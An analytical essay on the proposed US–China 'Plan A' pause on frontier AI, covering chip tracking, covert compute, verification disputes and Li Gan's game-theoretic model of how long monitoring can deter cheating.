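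Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) how the two countries would track the chips. They would jointly control the few companies that design and make them, trace existing chips through sales records, and move them all to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, put its initial cost at a few billion dollars and say it would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

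Companies would also have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. This is meant to help dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, so that nobody can gain a decisive lead in secret.

The last safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction", named after the nuclear doctrine. Each country puts its chips where the other can disable them. In an example from Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, America builds nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips run only while China keeps sending them encrypted "continue" messages.

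The plan needs something this drastic because it lets the stock of chips grow throughout the pause. If the deal collapsed, a government could switch all those chips to AI research at once, and progress might be much faster than if nobody had paused. Forethought calls this idle capacity dry tinder. How much danger it adds depends on what would have happened without a deal. If an uncontrolled race would almost certainly have killed everyone, a faster race is hardly worse. But if the risk was 10%, and a shortage of chips would have kept AI from improving itself very quickly, a failed deal could leave the world in far more danger than no deal.

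### What a hidden project could do

AI Futures Project expects the two governments to locate about 98.5% of existing chips. In its supplement on covert projects, it estimates that a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The middle estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million worldwide by 2029 in the scenario.

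That is a lot of hidden compute by today's standards, enough to finish the 100-day training run from earlier examples in less than a week. The project's confidence comes from how little it is compared with what everyone else has. One branch of the scenario assumes 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents, while about 100 million are used openly for AI research. Plan A calculates that, with a two-hundredth of the open compute, the covert team would need more than a decade before its AI could improve itself fast enough to give China a decisive advantage.

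A reader asked how this could take ten years when the scenario's open race covers the same ground in about one. The reply was that compute is the main driver of progress. But the covert team could also copy algorithms from everyone else's published research. The plan therefore tries to hold back new algorithms and gain capability mainly by adding chips, since a hidden laboratory can't copy a data centre from a paper, and this choice also produces the dry tinder.

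Some readers wanted to ban publication instead. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's launch post, one argued that scientists might discover a method efficient enough to need only modest hardware, and that criminal penalties for sharing such work would delay the discovery. Another objected that if American and Chinese inspectors sat in each other's laboratories and nobody else saw the results, both governments would learn of the method and each could run it secretly on a few chips. I find this objection to secrecy persuasive, but publication doesn't solve the problem either, because it would give the method to everyone.

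### Who decides what the evidence means

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for describing in detail how the two countries would watch and threaten each other while barely explaining how they would settle a disagreement. The best example is in the scenario itself. In 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they "bargain and threaten", and Xi agrees to a ban on condition that America accepts the same one.

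The critic argues that states sign agreements to narrow what they have to fight about. A government would want to know what happens between the first complaint and the destruction of a large part of its economy. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had argued over how much structure to impose, would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one, and thought even a loose deal would improve on the present. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection that governments might refuse to sign because the deal is loose.

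The critic then compared the threat with nuclear deterrence, which depends on radar that can show whether missiles are coming. A dangerous advance in AI gives no such signal. Governments would have to rely on experts who disagree, and each government would suspect that the other might disable its chips for an unrelated reason. China, for example, might do so if its economy came to depend less on AI than America's.

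Others have made a related criticism about the people who interpret the evidence, who must decide whether a gap in the chip accounts is a clerical error or part of a secret project, and whether a company's safety case is sound. In the project's account of how the deal could fail, the monitoring mostly works, but regulators defer to companies or leaders explain the warnings away. The threat of losing one's chips discourages deliberate cheating, but it doesn't stop an official from choosing the most convenient reading of ambiguous evidence. American agencies disagreed for years about the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar, even though they had good photographs of it. Daley suggests agreeing beforehand on what counts as a serious breach, which would leave officials less to argue about.

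It is also unclear whether Plan A's technical limits would slow training enough. In a declared data centre, the plan would remove the fast network that connects racks of chips and restrict traffic on the slower one. If each rack could send 10 megabytes a second, which is probably enough for text, sending the corrections for a trillion-weight model would take about 28 hours at one byte per weight. But researchers have trained a much smaller model with heavily compressed corrections. With the same compression, each exchange would take about 46 minutes, and a rack might need one after every five minutes of computing. That would slow training about tenfold. One reviewer of the plan thinks the target should be a 1,000-fold slowdown, because the declared chips would then be no more useful for secret training than 0.1% as many chips hidden elsewhere.

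Wiping the racks' memory regularly would help, but in a first test by Amodo Design, wiping a rack took about a day and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. One of the plan's authors thinks moving the storage drives out of the racks could cut the time to under an hour, but nobody seems to have tried it.

Plan A assumes that China would want the deal because it is losing the race in 2029. The critic puts the American lead at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity, so its leaders may not believe they need one of the most invasive agreements in history. The author replied that whichever side is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so a stronger China would make America more eager for one. Semafor likened the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders put aside politics and greed.

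### How long a follower needs to catch up

All these arguments concern whether someone would notice a breach and act on it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, examines how quickly they would have to act. Gan asks how long a country that is behind would need to overtake a paused leader, and how that time changes as both sides accumulate chips.

In the model, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which covers everything it learns from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share d of the remaining gap. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

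T* = (1/d) × ln(1 + u) months,

where u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops.

Suppose the follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace, with 80% of its progress coming from diffusion. Then u is about 4, and d works out at about 13% a month. The formula gives

(1/0.13) × ln(5) ≈ 12 months.

The follower takes twelve months to close a six-month lag because it has less and less to learn from the leader, which has stopped advancing, as it catches up. If all its progress had come from its own research, it would have caught up in six months.

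The 12 months and the six-month lag are judgements by AI Futures Project, and Gan calculated, rather than measured, how much of the follower's progress diffusion would have to supply for both to hold. That share would be 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag.

The full simulation adds growth in compute, which doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. Better models also speed up research. During a mutual pause, neither side's models improve and the gap between them stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips. It needs 12 months to catch up if it starts on the first day of the pause, 8.61 months if it starts after a year, and 5.74 months if it starts after two.

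Inspectors who can be sure of finding a secret programme within ten months would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. Iran's breakout time would have shrunk similarly as its permitted centrifuges improved. But American negotiators could see that decline in the Iran deal's schedule, whereas a pause on training can look stable while the time to respond shrinks.

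### The price of deterrence

Gan then asks whether two governments would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. The model gives each country the same payoffs.

| What happens | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It cheats, and the other side does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while the other side advances | 0.6 |

These figures come from simple assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to a country and full control of the technology is worth 4. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each expects half the control, for a payoff of 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that cheats successfully gets full control, for a payoff of 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

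If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other side restarts its own programme and both end up racing. The temptation to cheat, x, compares what a country gains over racing by cheating successfully with what it gains by cooperating:

x = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383.

Let m be the rate at which monitoring would expose a breach, in findings a month, and w the response window in months. The chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). For cheating not to pay, m must be at least x/w. With a window of 12 months, that is

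0.383 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.032 findings a month.

There is also a most that each country will pay. Monitoring costs 27 units for each monthly finding, and neither country will spend more on it than it gains by cooperating instead of racing:

(2.5 − 1.0) ÷ 27 ≈ 0.056 findings a month.

At first the minimum is well below the maximum. As the time to respond shrinks, the minimum rises and the maximum stays the same.

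| Months into the pause | Response window | Minimum monitoring | Value of pausing after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so after two years both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The limits meet at month 18.9, when the response window has shrunk to 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months.

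Halving the cost of monitoring doubles the maximum and keeps cooperation going until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheat to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause never begins. Slow decisions also shorten cooperation. If the honest side needs one month to restart after a finding, cooperation ends at month 14.8 instead of month 18.9, and if it needs two months, cooperation ends at month 10.9. Compute that doubles every three months instead of six has the same effect as a two-month delay.

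### How far to trust the dates

In this model, monitoring at the minimum rate has only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, so a breakout still succeeds 68% of the time. It deters cheating because a government that weighs its average gains finds cheating no better than complying. A defence ministry would probably want a much lower chance of being overtaken. Cutting that chance to 10% would require ln(10) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.19 findings a month from the first day, more than three times the highest rate that either country would accept.

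It is also unclear that being overtaken would be a disaster. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start passes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still finishes first, at month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. The calculation therefore assumes, as Gan acknowledges, that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it for a military or cyber operation before the leader recovered. I think this assumption matters most, because without it the follower's breakout is not decisive and the calculated date matters little.

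The payoffs are invented, and the results change with the assumed danger of racing. In the simulation, racing leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. If governments believed that, the leader would rather stay paused and fall behind than restart a race that would probably kill everyone. Its threat to restart would not be believable, so no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. A race would become safe enough to make the threat believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and by month 10.4 monitoring would cost too much. If racing is much safer, at 28%, the threat is believable from the beginning, but cooperating offers so little benefit that the agreement lasts barely more than a day.

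Some omissions make the dates too optimistic. Gan assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and the cost of monitoring includes only resources, not the risk of exposing secrets, which Coe and Vaynman think makes states refuse inspection. The leader's own window stays at 12 months, although its chips multiply too. If a secret American advance became decisive after making as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months, China's time to respond would run out first, and the date would move to month 12.4.

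Other omissions work the opposite way. Governments that expected to renew the agreement repeatedly would have more to lose by cheating, and monitoring might get cheaper. If both sides promised to do equal amounts of safety research, the pause would also be more valuable, and Gan estimates that this would extend cooperation to month 25.5.

The exact months are therefore not reliable predictions. The decline in the response window is a much more reliable result, because it depends only on the follower being able to use additional chips. The result is almost the same, month 19.1, if unrestrained AI takes 36 months instead of 18 to progress from automating software work on AI to surpassing the best human scientists.

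### How far China trails

ChinaTalk reports that China lags by about seven months, close to Gan's six. It also estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind a moving American frontier if it could not learn from American models. That estimate is not directly comparable to Gan's 12-month catch-up time, which is an estimate of how long a follower that continues to learn from the leader would take to reach a frontier that has stopped.

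ChinaTalk's author suspects the real lead is about two months longer than the published comparison, because American companies often keep their best models private for months. Following may also save China more than the 6.5 months that the Institute for Progress attributes to distillation. For example, Chinese laboratories can wait for training data and reinforcement learning environments to get cheaper, and copy techniques that American companies have shown to work.

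The follower in Gan's model seems to have too little compute to represent China. Its own research proceeds as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute, but the Institute for Progress estimates that the US has a 16-fold advantage, which implies about 6%. In the variant closest to that estimate, the follower has about 7% and gets 61% of its progress from diffusion. It then catches up in 9.1 months, and cooperation ends at month 8.0 instead of month 18.9.

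The simple formula shows how a longer lead would offset this. It leaves out the growth in compute while the follower catches up.

| China's lag when the pause begins | Catch-up time if 80% of its progress comes from diffusion | Catch-up time if 61% does |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months, Gan's assumption | 12 months | 9 months |
| 7 months, the average for released models | 14 months | 11 months |
| 9 months, with two months of unreleased progress | 18 months | 14 months |

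Gan's 12 months is thus a reasonable middle value for today's gap, even though some of the assumptions behind it look wrong for China. But according to ChinaTalk, China is closest to the United States in coding, which matters most for cyberattacks and for automating AI research, so the time to respond to those dangers may be shorter than any estimate in the table.

Better security at American laboratories would lengthen the time a follower needs to catch up. In Gan's simulation, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to that time, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. Neither change fits Plan A, which calls for publishing the research and letting everyone's compute grow.

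### A five-year pause between near equals

By 2035, Plan A would, by design, have removed most of America's lead. In Gan's model this makes a pause harder to keep, because a follower no longer has to catch up before moving ahead. If the two countries start equal, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country in front, so the key factor is how big a lead must be to be decisive.

If the progress required equals what a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4. If it equals what the programme makes in its full 18 months, cooperation lasts until month 22.8. Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months. By Gan's formula, monitoring would have to cost only about 8% of the assumed amount for a pause that long to survive in the 12-month case. The comparison is loose because Gan's pause begins when AI can automate software work on AI, while Plan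 A's begins much later, when models are as good as the best experts.

A more important difference is that Gan's cheat secretly runs a whole national programme, whereas under Plan A nearly all of a country's chips would be in data centres that the other side audits. A cheat would have to defeat the monitoring there or rely on its hidden chips. A hidden project with 1.5% of a full programme's research compute would work at about 12% of its speed (√0.015 ≈ 0.12). If it could not obtain more chips, it would need nearly 12 years to make the progress that the full programme, with its growing compute, makes in its first 12 months. This figure is close to AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade, but it ignores anything the hidden team learns from published research.

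The short windows in Gan's model apply mainly if the audits fail, or if a country breaks the deal openly and uses everything it has. Other countries wouldn't need time to detect an open breach, so they would have the whole window to respond. But the growth in chips still shortens that window every year.

Freezing the number of chips would stop this. One commenter on the launch post preferred a version of the plan that mainly restricts the supply of compute, and thought it might gain 15 to 30 years. But hidden chips would then matter more. A secret stock of 500,000 is a small fraction of 200 million, but it would be a serious threat if governments had dismantled most of the rest. A government should therefore want few chips in the world if it worries mainly about an open breach, but it might prefer many if it worries mainly about a secret project and can see where the chips are.

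Under Plan A, the honest side responds to an open breach by disabling the cheater's chips. This avoids the weakness in Gan's version, where the honest side can respond only by restarting a race it may consider suicidal. But the honest side would probably lose its own chips in return, and much of its economy with them.
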